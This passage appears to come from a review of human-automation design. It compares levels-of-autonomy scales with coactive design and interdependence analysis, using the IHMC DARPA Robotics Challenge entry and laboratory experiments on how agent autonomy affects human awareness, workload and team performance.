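Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table is built from six elements. Three are work on the task (getting options, selecting an action and starting it), and three are coordination between the two parties (requesting options, approving an action and telling someone about it). A step up the scale can involve either kind. Between levels 4 and 5, the computer takes over carrying out the action, whereas between levels 7 and 8, the only change is that it stops volunteering reports.

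A higher rank does not always mean more power, either. A computer that gathers options may already have made the decision if it filters them and the person has no other way to find out what they were, even though it seems to have less autonomy than a computer that chooses among options. The rank can also misrepresent a machine's overall autonomy. Johnson and colleagues describe a machine near the middle of the scale that does all the work on a task, but only when a person requests it and does not object. Its rank makes it semi-autonomous, but it is fully autonomous in self-sufficiency and has no autonomy in self-directedness.

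Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on several airlines that had given their pilots rigid definitions of levels of automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations, and these combinations did not form a single order. After some experience, the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

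Defenders of levels respond by ranking each function separately. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises Kaber and Endsley's position, though its account is not neutral, since Endsley chaired the committee. On this view, levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a given function, and each function's level can change during the work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also holds that simplifying the model of stages and levels in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

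This answer deals with much of the Board's complaint, but Jamieson and Skraaning warn that researchers who keep adding separate scales will end up describing each system individually and lose the general predictions that made levels useful. Anyone who gives this answer also concedes that one number for a whole agent is too coarse to design from. Zheng and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, because they expect to promote individual tasks of their advisory system to A3 while leaving others at A2.

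### Moving one function changes the others

Critics say that designers who use levels of autonomy believe what Christoffersen and Woods called the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over one piece of work without changing the rest. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a computer that used to present options now goes on to select one. The person loses an opportunity to steer and no longer sees the alternatives. Similarly, developers might have the billing agent pick the best of three possible repairs instead of listing them. An engineer who used to read the list would have noticed that one repair touched the finance department's table, and must now find this out some other way.

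This charge is unfair to the people who devised the scales. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and gave this as a reason for choosing levels carefully. The National Academies report presents levels as a systematic way to study such changes. Its committee concluded that people are most likely to lose track of events when a machine takes over an entire function, from gathering information to acting on it, and least likely when the machine helps them gather and combine information. A developer who knows only an agent's levels can use this finding to spot that risk early.

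Jamieson and Skraaning reply that such predictions rest mainly on studies of students doing simple laboratory tasks and have little support from complex workplaces. Even if the predictions hold, they are too general for the billing example. The developers could infer from them that engineers may become less aware of what the agent is doing, but not that engineers learned about the finance report from the list of repairs.

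### What people must be able to see, anticipate and redirect

Level 6 in the original table requires the computer to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues noticed that the table includes no function for stopping. It also doesn't mention that the person has to watch while the computer works. To show what was missing, they added two columns to an altered version of level 6, one for what the person depends on the computer for and one for what the computer depends on the person for. Before approving an action, the person might need the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence. To select a good action, the computer might need the person's preferences and any constraints on the work. It also needs to be told what to report, when, and to whom.

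Two agents can have the same level of autonomy but differ in how well they help people catch problems. Suppose two billing agents both ask for approval before changing the database, which puts them both at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. One displays the command and the name of the table. The other adds that the finance report reads the same table and that the agent has not tested the report. An engineer is much more likely to catch a problem with the report when using the second agent.

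People who build automated systems have made similar complaints. At a workshop Jamieson attended in 2014, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger said that a group working on drilling automation had been reviewing levels over its last five or six meetings. When he asked whether anyone present found them useful, nobody said yes. Similarly, when Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, research on levels didn't help them decide whether the crew should deal with many automated agents or just one, or whether a single operator should handle that dialogue or the whole crew should hear it.

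Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels as "handy", and argued that the car industry had adopted them and that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. They thought the lack of a replacement was no reason to trust a poor guide, and that the car scale was an unproven compromise among interested parties. They were also wary of replacing levels with teamwork, because designers who focused only on that idea could miss other options. Sheridan was more pessimistic than either side. He expected the design of large systems to remain "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", which would disappoint both the defenders of levels and anyone hoping for a science of interdependence.

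Kaber gave a better answer after the debate, in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), which assigned each of the competing methods to a stage in a system's life. Designers would use levels of autonomy at the concept stage to identify feasible divisions of labour. They would use coactive design when they settle the details and test prototypes, and again when an old system is due for revision. Under this arrangement, it doesn't matter that a level gives designers little guidance on displays, because they can use coactive design for those.

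Besides ranking the levels, Feng and colleagues describe the user's means of control at each one, such as a shared document that both the user and the agent can edit at level 2. But they leave open when an agent should consult its user, how to hand a task over smoothly, and how to keep approval from becoming a formality. An analysis of interdependence is supposed to settle these questions.

### More automation with more human control

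*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, rather than a single scale on which more automation always means less control. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, which pianists prefer. A mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs.

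Shneiderman accepts some limits on human control. A pilot can engage a jet's reverse thrusters only when a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground, and few passengers would want the pilot to have more freedom than that. He also rejects the language of teamwork, citing Johnson and colleagues' "co-active partners" as an example, because he sees a computer as something that people operate. Under his approach, an engineer would still get a clear view of the billing agent and good controls, but there would be less room for the agent to have expectations of the engineer.

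A defender of levels can account for the surgical robot by rating each stage of the task separately. The surgeon decides where to cut and the machine helps make the cut, so the robot's autonomy is low at the decision stage and higher at the action stage. For any single decision, human control does trade off against the agent's autonomy. If an engineer gains a veto over the billing agent's change to the table, the agent can no longer make that change without consent and has lost some authority.

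Feng and colleagues' scale is harder to defend on this point, because it combines how often the agent needs something from the user with what the user can do to the agent, and these can vary separately. On the scale, both decline as the level rises. The user can take over at level 2, can only comment and pause at level 3, and has only an off switch at level 5. The technology doesn't require the two to decline together. A billing agent could work all night without needing anyone and still accept a correction whenever an engineer offered one. Such an agent fits none of the five descriptions well, although many users would probably prefer it to agents that do.

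### Permission and interaction design

The two approaches mostly serve different purposes. A level sets what an agent may do before someone else has to consent. A manager can rule that no agent above A3 may touch live customer data, an auditor can check whether the company kept to the rule, and a regulator can attach duties to a threshold. A rule against "insufficient observability" would be much harder to enforce. An analysis of interdependence identifies what the engineer needs to see before consenting, and which remarks from the engineer the agent has to be able to use. It does not determine whether the agent should need the engineer's consent, or the finance department's, which depends on who bears the loss if the change goes wrong and how much risk the company will accept.

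Researchers have therefore tried to combine them. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level of autonomy as one choice within a broader model of how people oversee machines. *Designing by Degree* combines levels with "team design patterns", reusable solutions to recurring problems in teamwork between people and automation.

Kaber's sequence still sets the permission too early, because the right permission depends on details that he leaves until later. ExxonMobil could grant its data-repair system A3 because people could verify its output and reverse its actions. If the supervisors had seen only a progress bar, the same permission would have been reckless. Feng and colleagues make a similar point when they compare an agent that earns money by itself with one that fails until its user gives a simple approval. They place the two at different levels but consider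 the risks similar. The protection that approval gives depends largely on whether the user understands what will happen next. Designers therefore need at least a rough analysis of interdependence before they set a level, and need to repeat it when the agent or its surroundings change.

The approaches do conflict when developers treat a higher level as progress. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and Zheng and colleagues expect companies to reduce agents' permissions as well as expand them. But a team aiming for the next level has a reason to remove any contact with the user that would count as involvement. That contact will include requests for help that a better agent would not need to make, and also remarks like the engineer's about the finance report. The team cannot use the scale to tell them apart.

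## The coactive design method and its trial in a robotics competition

Coactive design helps developers distinguish help that a machine needs from help that is merely useful. Johnson and colleagues developed it because most advice on teamwork was of little use to engineers. It listed desirable traits, such as clear roles and effective communication, but a programmer who knows that a robot should communicate well still doesn't know what to put on the operator's screen or when the robot should stop and wait.

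The method has three processes. Designers first identify the relationships between people and machines that could help with a task, and work out what each relationship requires. They then select and build mechanisms that meet those requirements. Finally, they evaluate how each change affects the rest of the system, because a new mechanism can weaken a relationship that another part of the work depends on. Designers often return to an earlier process after this evaluation.

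### The interdependence analysis table

Designers mainly use an interdependence analysis table to identify interdependencies. On the left, they break the task into subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis, and list the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing, knowledge or decision-making. The remaining columns show different ways to share the work, each with one party performing the subtask and the others supporting. One robot and one operator have two possible arrangements, since either can perform the subtask while the other supports.

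The designers then colour each cell. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the performer is to succeed |
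| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

For example, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow as a performer, and a person who could point out the mug is yellow as a supporter. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds is orange as a performer for anything heavier, and a person who helps it lift the load is orange as a supporter. A robot that can find the shortest route much faster than a person is green as a supporter if the person could find the way alone.

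In a supporter's column, orange marks hard interdependence, while yellow and green mark soft interdependence. A designer who only wanted the robot to work alone would look at its performer column and stop once every cell was green. The supporter columns would still show what help might be useful, which Feng and colleagues' certification test does not show.

The table is a limited guide to what to build. Its colours record the designers' own judgements, and they are coarse because yellow covers both a robot that fails one time in a hundred and one that fails every other time. The table also has no column for how serious a failure would be or how much attention the help would take. Johnson and colleagues present it as a way to find the available options and leave designers to choose among them.

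### From a table row to a yes-or-no question

Johnson and colleagues use a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis to show how a row of the table leads to requirements. The robot could steer around obstacles by itself, but it sometimes misjudged whether something in its path was an obstacle. A person looking at a picture could often tell. In the row for interpreting obstacles, the robot is therefore yellow as performer and the person yellow as supporter.

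If the designer decides to support this relationship, three requirements follow. The robot must show the person the obstacle, because the person cannot judge it without seeing it (observability). The person's answer must be able to change what the robot does (directability). The person must also be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on (predictability). None of these requirements arises if the designer decides that the robot should judge obstacles alone.

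Fong met all three with a handheld computer. When the robot was unsure, the screen showed an image of the obstacle with a question such as "Can I drive through?", and the person answered yes or no. Other mechanisms would have worked too, and Johnson and colleagues expect choosing between them to remain more of an art than a science. Their main criterion is whether a mechanism is sufficient. They also suggest looking for mechanisms that serve several relationships at once. For example, a regular progress update can show both how a job is going and when it has finished.

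If nobody answered in time, Fong's robot made the decision itself. Without that time limit, the robot would have stood still whenever the person was busy, and it would have depended on help that the designer intended to be optional. The third process, evaluating the change, exists to catch such side effects.

### A competition meant to reward autonomy

Johnson and several of his co-authors worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest to produce robots that could help after disasters. The first phase, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, took place in simulation. Of 126 initial entrants, 26 teams in eight countries qualified to operate a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder.

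The robot had three tasks: walk across mud, hills and debris; pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task over 56 hours, with 30 minutes and up to four points for each attempt. The teams did not know beforehand where the objects would be or how stiff the valve was.

DARPA delayed all communication between operator and robot by at least half a second, and it restricted how much data they could exchange, with the stated aim of encouraging autonomous solutions. It ranked teams on their points, their speed and how little data they used. The IHMC team accepted a worse data score to gain the benefits of involving the operator. The penalty was modest, as IHMC had the fourth-best data score and the third-best time among the nine teams in the published results.

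### Picking up the hose

Johnson and colleagues explain their use of the method through one part of the second task, picking up the hose. The team reached a different decision for each of four subtasks:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out footsteps | Could do it | Could hardly help, because of the delay | Leave it to the robot |
| Recognising the hose | Could not do it | Could do it easily from the video | Leave it to the operator |
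| Positioning the hand | Unreliable | Unreliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grasp | Could not do it | Could do it, given a good view | Give the operator that view |

Balance was the critical part of the design. With a half-second delay, an operator cannot help a robot that has begun to topple. Since the operator could not make up for poor walking software, the team put a lot of work into making that software reliable.

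The team did not try to automate recognising the hose, because they did not expect a program to match the operator. But the robot still needed the hose's position to walk up to it and grasp it. The team therefore gave the operator a virtual hose to drag onto the real one in the video or in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to step and stand. Drift in the robot's estimate of its own position would otherwise have been hard to see, but it made the virtual hose slide away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such adjustments during the hose runs.

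The robot's hand hid the hose in the camera image, so the team gave operators a second view of the three-dimensional model, which they could turn to any angle to check the grasp. Operators changed the angle an average of 34 times per run, and they issued 87% of their commands through this view rather than the one from the robot's head.

Moving the arm was difficult because it had six joints and could not reach every position. Before moving the real arm, the operator moved a virtual one, which turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it could not.

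Operators gave 99% of their arm commands in this way. For the other 1%, they set the joints one by one with an older, clumsier control that the team had kept. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without it. A developer who looked only at how often operators used each control would probably have removed this one, even though it was needed in the few situations that the better control could not handle.

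### Why the recorded grasp failed

The hose task was limited enough that the team considered automating all of it, and they tried to automate the grasping and lifting. They recorded the commands from a successful attempt as a script and played it back. This should have worked if the hard part was finding the right sequence of movements.

The script failed repeatedly because, as the table shows, the robot could not check its own grasp and was unreliable at positioning its hand. An operator giving the commands one at a time had compensated for both weaknesses. The script issued the same commands but left no opportunity for checks and corrections between them.

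In the second version, the script advanced one step at a time and displayed each action before the robot carried it out. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming but could not redirect the robot, only abandon the script and record a new one. In the third version, the operator could also change a step, repeat it or skip it. According to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team's final report to its funders, each scripted command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just entered it, partly to reduce automation surprises. The team also defined the movements relative to the virtual hose, so that moving the hose on the screen adjusted the whole script.

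Operators used about ten scripts in each hose run, or 50 in total, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operators paused nine times to check how a script was doing and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed to achieve their purpose. The operators recovered from all eight by trying again, making adjustments or using a different method.

If the robot were scored on finishing without help, all 25 scripts with interventions would count against it. That would probably overstate its weakness, because some of the pauses were checks on scripts that might have succeeded anyway. Johnson and colleagues do not report how many would have failed without a person watching. The eight recoveries are firmer evidence that the robot needed help, because the script had already gone wrong and a person found another way to finish the job.

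The three versions of the script are also the closest this case comes to a controlled comparison. The same team attempted the same grasp with the same robot, first without support for the operator's involvement and then with increasing support. But Johnson and colleagues report only "many frustrating failures" with the first version, without a success rate, and everyone had practised more by the time the third version was ready.

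### How much the winning score proves

IHMC won with 52 of the 60 available points, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. DARPA had set up the contest to encourage autonomy, but the result shows that a team can design for the operator's involvement and win without losing much speed.

The competition does not show that coactive design was the reason for IHMC's result. No second IHMC team built a system for the same robot by another method, and the people who judged the method a success had invented it and used it in the competition. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same mechanisms without it. They claim that the method makes such results repeatable, which a single competition cannot test.

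The scores for the separate tasks point to other explanations. By IHMC's account, the team earned all 20 points for walking, 19 of 20 for the hose and 13 of 20 for driving. Walking depended most on balance, and the team had already written substantial walking software before the competition. The operator did contribute by choosing the route, and the interface coloured each planned footstep according to how risky it looked. But a team with the same interface and worse balance would presumably have scored lower.

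The driving results also complicate the simple claim that more human control brought more success. The team had written two programs that let the robot drive itself, but ran out of time to integrate them, and physical artefacts in the simulation made them hard to use. Operators therefore steered with the arrow keys. The team scored only one point in each of its first two driving attempts, largely because of trouble getting into the car and preparing to drive. It earned full marks in the last two. These results don't show whether the self-driving programs would have done better.

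Practice is another possible explanation. The team treated the challenge partly as a sporting event. Anyone could try out as an operator, but candidates had to earn full marks at a task consistently and requalify whenever the software changed. Team members built extra practice courses with thicker mud, steeper hills and the spigot on the other side of the table. No operator handled more than one task during the competition. This kind of preparation might have gained other teams several points, whatever their design philosophy.

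Johnson and colleagues attribute their score to resilience rather than flawless performance, and the number of falls is consistent with this. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. In one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to reverse to avoid a building. The robot's automatic routine for changing gear failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what had happened and engaged reverse by another method. The team did not recover from every failure. The only point it lost on the hose task came in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table.

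For the wider question about capable agents, a more important limit is that the robot depended on the operator for abilities it lacked. It could not recognise the hose or check its own grasp, so almost any sensible design would have kept a person involved at those points. The case is therefore better evidence about how to support a machine that lacks abilities than about whether to support one that has them all.

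### The finals of 2015

The later phases used a physical Atlas. IHMC came second in the trials in December 2013 and again in the finals in June 2015, where 23 teams competed. KAIST, a research university in South Korea, won the finals. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The organizers deliberately degraded communication between the robots and their operators. IHMC's robot completed all eight tasks on its second day in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

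The first day of the competition showed what could go wrong with a person so closely involved. The robot fell on the rubble because the operator commanded a long step down without realising that he or she needed to select different settings for it. It fell again on the stairs, where the team was short of time and the software had a bug. IHMC guarded against operator mistakes by adding people. A co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist of errors made in practice, and two others planned strategy, so running one robot took four people. The team found that a co-pilot could prevent many failures, but adding people is an expensive way to do so.

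The team also moved towards more autonomy, which it reported was necessary because of the time limit and the restrictions on communication. It added computer vision to help the operator locate objects, a kind of work it had left entirely to people two years earlier. Coactive design allows this, since the method's tables should change as the robot's capacities do. But the change means that the method's own developers found some human involvement too slow to keep.

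Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied the teams as outside observers in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They watched the operators of 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and followed all 23 robots on the course. They broke the tasks into subtasks and compared each team's methods with its completion times, number of attempts and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, and if they combined data from several sensors in displays that the operator could view from different frames of reference. The finding about displays fits IHMC's experience with its movable view of the hose.

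This is better evidence than IHMC's own account because it covers most of the teams and the observers were not judging their own design, but it only shows correlations among 20 teams that differed in their robots, budgets and skill. "Balance" also only partly supports coactive design. The Robot Report quotes Tony Stentz, who led Carnegie Mellon University's third-placed team, as saying that the robot does what it is good at and the human does the same. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, a leading member of the KAIST team also credited a balance between human operation and the robot's own recognition of its surroundings. Designers can achieve that sort of balance by dividing up the tasks well. Coactive design also claims that people and machines should be able to help with each other's share, and none of these comparisons tests that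 claim separately.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues competed in the finals and collected reports from other teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* All of the top six teams had made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking that the robots were the main problem. They left thinking that it was the operators, who were responsible for the robots' good performance and also for many of their failures.

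Atkeson and colleagues took this as a reason to improve the interaction between people and robots rather than to take people out. They judged that interaction to be the most cost-effective area for further research, and no robot in the finals had been either fully autonomous or fully under remote control. They wanted interfaces that prevent mistakes, limit the damage and make mistakes easy to undo.

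Atkeson and colleagues disagreed with IHMC's practice. They argued for showing the operator as little information and as few options as possible, even though operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green button to go and a larger red one to stop. IHMC would have lost three hose runs with a two-button interface, but its robot fell on the rubble because of a setting that the operator had to remember. Designers could address both problems by keeping the rarely needed controls without making ordinary success depend on choosing among them. A robot that recognised a long step down and adjusted its own settings would have spared the operator one choice without taking away any control.

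The robot used by Atkeson's team shows how a machine can make intervention easier. It estimated the forces between itself and its surroundings, and froze when they indicated that it was about to push itself over. Stopping gave the distant operator enough time to step in, which prevented several falls in practice and in the contest. The robot only had to detect the problem early enough for the operator to diagnose and solve it.

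The competition also included a clear case of a robot needing to manage alone. As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, Carnegie Mellon's other robot, CHIMP, lost its connection to its operators while driving on the second day and crashed the car. They thought it could easily have been programmed to stop, or even to drive the whole course. Unlike Fong's robot, which had a rule for when nobody answered, CHIMP evidently lacked an adequate one. If a robot relies on a person's help, its designers need to decide what it will do without that help, and a robot driving a car needs some autonomy for this.

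A robot could do well at the finals and work well with its operator without being ready for a disaster. Many robots needed people to pick them up or free them during the contest. Atkeson and colleagues thought that, of the teams that attempted every task, only their own and CHIMP's might have got through both days without such help. They did not include IHMC, whose robot placed second.

DARPA chose Boston Engineering to lead a team of independent researchers at its events. The firm's design recommendations included balancing responsibility between operator and robot and minimising the number of operators. The second recommendation is a useful check on the first, because a system that gets excellent results with a four-person crew can still be a poor choice for an emergency service with one trained operator.

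### From competition scripts to humanoid robots in 2026

After the finals, the IHMC team tried to reduce the operator's workload without removing the operator's influence. It combined simple behaviours, such as walking to a place or grasping an object, into longer ones, and included in each a way for the robot and the operator to exchange information. In one demonstration, an Atlas robot picked balls up from the floor by itself. An operator who saw that the robot had planned a bad footstep could pause the behaviour, move the footstep and let the robot continue from the same point. If the robot was searching a cluttered room for something the operator could already see, the operator could tell it where to look.

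These are forms of soft interdependence, and the team added them to behaviours that the robot could sometimes complete alone. But IHMC, the laboratory that did most to establish coactive design, described its ultimate goal as completing the challenge tasks entirely autonomously and with fairly high reliability. It kept the operator's view and controls in place while working towards that goal.

IHMC still uses that approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes software for robots that walk and handle objects, tested mainly on Alex, an electric humanoid built at IHMC. The software's architecture is based on coactive design, affordance templates (reusable descriptions of how to handle a kind of object) and behaviour trees (which organise actions into a branching structure). The paper lists observability, predictability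 and directability among twenty desirable characteristics, along with speed, reliability and independence from external systems.

The system now does much more on its own than it did with the hose scripts. Alex can go through doors repeatedly with no operator input, and software detects the kind of objects that the team left people to recognise in 2013. Operators can still preview the robot's movements and edit a behaviour while the system is running. In the interdependence analysis table, many of the robot's cells have turned green, but its designers still support the interdependence between robot and operator on those tasks.

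This is continued use by the method's originators rather than independent adoption. Calvert was the co-pilot at the 2015 finals, and Johnson sat on the committee that examined the dissertation. The dissertation's three hypotheses concern how fast the robot can act, how quickly people can create new behaviours for it, and how quickly they can adapt and combine them. The last two give a reason to keep a behaviour easy to inspect and edit even when the robot performs it alone, because people will eventually need to adapt it, for example to a different door. They do not address how much an operator's attention adds while the robot goes through a door it can already manage.

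## Laboratory experiments that vary how autonomous a machine partner is

A machine that can do its whole task alone, such as opening a door, allows a better test of interdependence than one that lacks a necessary ability, such as recognising a hose. If people matter only because machines lack abilities, the fully capable machine should do best when people leave it alone. Researchers can build such a machine in the laboratory, at least for a simple task, and vary how much it decides for itself.

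In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) varied the autonomy of a software agent that never made a mistake. They predicted that more autonomy would improve the team's performance up to a point and then harm it, because the person would lose track of what the agent was doing.

### Delivering blocks with a faultless partner

The experiment used a computer game in which a person and the agent collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each moves a figure around a floor plan. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room.

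The agent searched the nearest unsearched room, the most common strategy among human players, and remembered everything it had seen. Because it was reliable, participants could not trust it too much. Johnson and colleagues also removed the detailed commands whenever the agent could handle a larger task, so nobody could under-use it. Any remaining problems would need a cause other than a mismatch between the agent's ability and its authority.

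| Condition | What the person tells the agent to do | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stepwise | Each single action, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2. Grouped | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3. Errand | Find a colour, or deliver one | Which rooms to search |
| 4. Whole job | Achieve the goal | Which rooms to search, which block to fetch, and when to deliver it |

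Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once in each condition. The agent sent a message only when it had finished what the person had asked for. This rule was the same in every condition, but it gave people less information as the agent's autonomy rose. A person who ordered every step knew where the agent was and what it was carrying, while a person who gave one order for the whole job heard nothing more until the end.

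Participants ranked the four conditions by how demanding the agent was to work with, and they found it less demanding as its autonomy rose. They also gave fewer commands. But when they ranked the conditions by how aware they had been of what the agent was doing and would do next, awareness fell as autonomy rose. Johnson and colleagues call this inability to keep track of a teammate's actions "opacity." Both trends in the rankings were far too strong to be chance. Because participants had to put the conditions in order, however, the rankings show how much they agreed, not how large the differences felt.

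### Did the opacity do any harm?

The evidence on performance is much weaker. Average completion times fell and then rose as autonomy increased, which matched the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Differences at least this large would occur about one time in five if autonomy had no effect.

Johnson and colleagues add that the whole-job condition was not the fastest for 83% of participants. This is weak evidence against that condition, because with four conditions, chance alone would make any one of them slower than the best for 75% of people. In a group of 24, 83% is 20 people instead of the expected 18, and chance would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

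The researchers reasonably attribute this to noise in the task. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a coordination error might waste 30. The experiment was therefore much too small to settle the question of speed. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation of a single run, and the same person's runs are only weakly correlated, reliably detecting a 30-second difference would take more than 400 participants.

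The errors give some support to the prediction. Players lost ten blocks in 96 runs, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them out of order, while the agent lost none. Five of these losses came in the whole-job condition and three in the stepwise one. Johnson and colleagues attribute the stepwise losses to workload and the whole-job losses to opacity. That is plausible, but ten losses is a small sample. If losses occurred at random across the conditions, at least five would fall in the whole-job condition about 8% of the time.

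Players also wasted time when both carried a block of the same colour. This happened almost only in the whole-job condition, largely because the experiment had the person choose the agent's colours in the other conditions. It still illustrates how giving an agent one more decision can create a new way to fail.

The best evidence of poor coordination is that the agent blocked the person's way into a room far more often in the whole-job condition than in any other. The agent also chose its own rooms in the errand condition, and it entered about the same number of rooms in every condition, so neither choosing its own rooms nor entering more of them explains the increase.

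The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the team did not finish its work significantly faster. Developers who measured only how long the agent kept working would have seen steady improvement.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose the errand condition and 17% chose the whole job. They also preferred the errand agent as a future partner, and described it as predictable and "automatic, but still have control". One reason they gave was that it placed little burden on them, although the whole-job agent needed fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues suggest that giving orders may not be the only kind of burden, and keeping track of a silent partner could be another.

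### The missing condition

No condition combined high autonomy with support for coordination. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out such support, apart from the notice of completion, to show what happens without it. The experiment therefore tests the harm of neglecting coordination but not the benefit of supporting it. To measure the benefit, they would have needed to compare the silent whole-job agent with one that did the same work but announced which block it would fetch.

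A defender of autonomy could accept every result and propose keeping an agent that does the whole job, but adding a line of status text. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the case for autonomy as a design target, because a developer who had only tested the agent alone would have seen it finish the job and had no reason to add the text.

A follow-up experiment gives some idea of what the text should contain. In *RT4T* (2015), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play the same game in teams of two to eight, talking freely. About 60% of what they said concerned the contents of the rooms or how a delivery was going. The teams could have finished without sharing this information, so sharing it was soft interdependence. When the required order of colours was simple, players mostly told each other where blocks were and divided the work. As the order became more complex,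 they shifted mainly to progress updates.

So which information is useful depends on the task, and a fixed status message might supply the wrong kind. But people also talk when it doesn't help, and Johnson and colleagues do not report whether the teams that shared more information finished sooner.

### Workers who preferred the robot's plan

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people did not like to keep the important decisions, though the errand agent's popularity might suggest that they do. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), had 24 people work with a wheeled robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model. The team had to fetch each of eight kits of parts from an inspection station and build it within ten minutes. The robot could fetch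 kits but not build them.

Each participant worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned everyone's tasks. In another, the participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. Gombolay and colleagues expected people to like the shared arrangement best.

Instead, participants most wanted to work with the robot again when it made all the assignments. It was also better at the job:

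| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time (seconds) | Assembly time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 |

Some participants disagreed with the majority. One said there was something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers, and others wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it. The participants were students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, and their own jobs were not at risk from the robot. Gombolay and colleagues accept that factory workers might feel differently.

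This was a good task for an algorithm. The robot had a measured time for every worker and knew all the constraints, so nothing corresponded to the finance report that only an engineer knows about. The main thing only the participants knew was which tasks they enjoyed.

The robot also coordinated the team under all three arrangements. It told both people when to start each piece of work, and they reported back when they started and finished. So the robot had a great deal of authority and the team also had a working channel for coordination, which is close to the combination missing from the block game. This went well, but Gombolay and colleagues never removed the channel, so they cannot show how much it contributed.

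Gombolay and colleagues also noticed a possible drawback of sharing authority. Participants who chose only their own tasks took more self-contained work than the robot would have given them in 58% of cases, compared with 38% when they planned for the whole team. People who control only their own share may try to avoid depending on anyone else, even if that makes the team slower. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment and offer it as a hypothesis to test.

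### Four drones and a menu

The scheduling robot's plans were more reliable than those of most real agents. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) studied a machine that was right about 92% of the time. Participants supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones photographed what they found, and the team had to mark each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones missed two targets on every mission, and they marked two incorrectly whenever they helped with the marking.

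Each of the 41 people in the analysis flew a five-minute mission under each of four levels of autonomy. The workload figures come from a standard questionnaire where higher scores mean more work.

| Level | How the team marks a target | Targets correct | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person decides unaided | 84.3% | 61.2 |
| Advice | The drone suggests an answer, and the person selects one | 85.0% | 60.8 |
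| Consent | The drone selects an answer, and the person confirms or changes it | 89.1% | 54.0 |
| Veto | The drone marks the target, and the person can review it | 88.5% | 52.6 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on both measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. On these measures alone, a developer could reasonably choose veto because it requires the least work from the person. But participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto than under consent, and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues give no significance tests for these two results. They think people became complacent once checking was optional.

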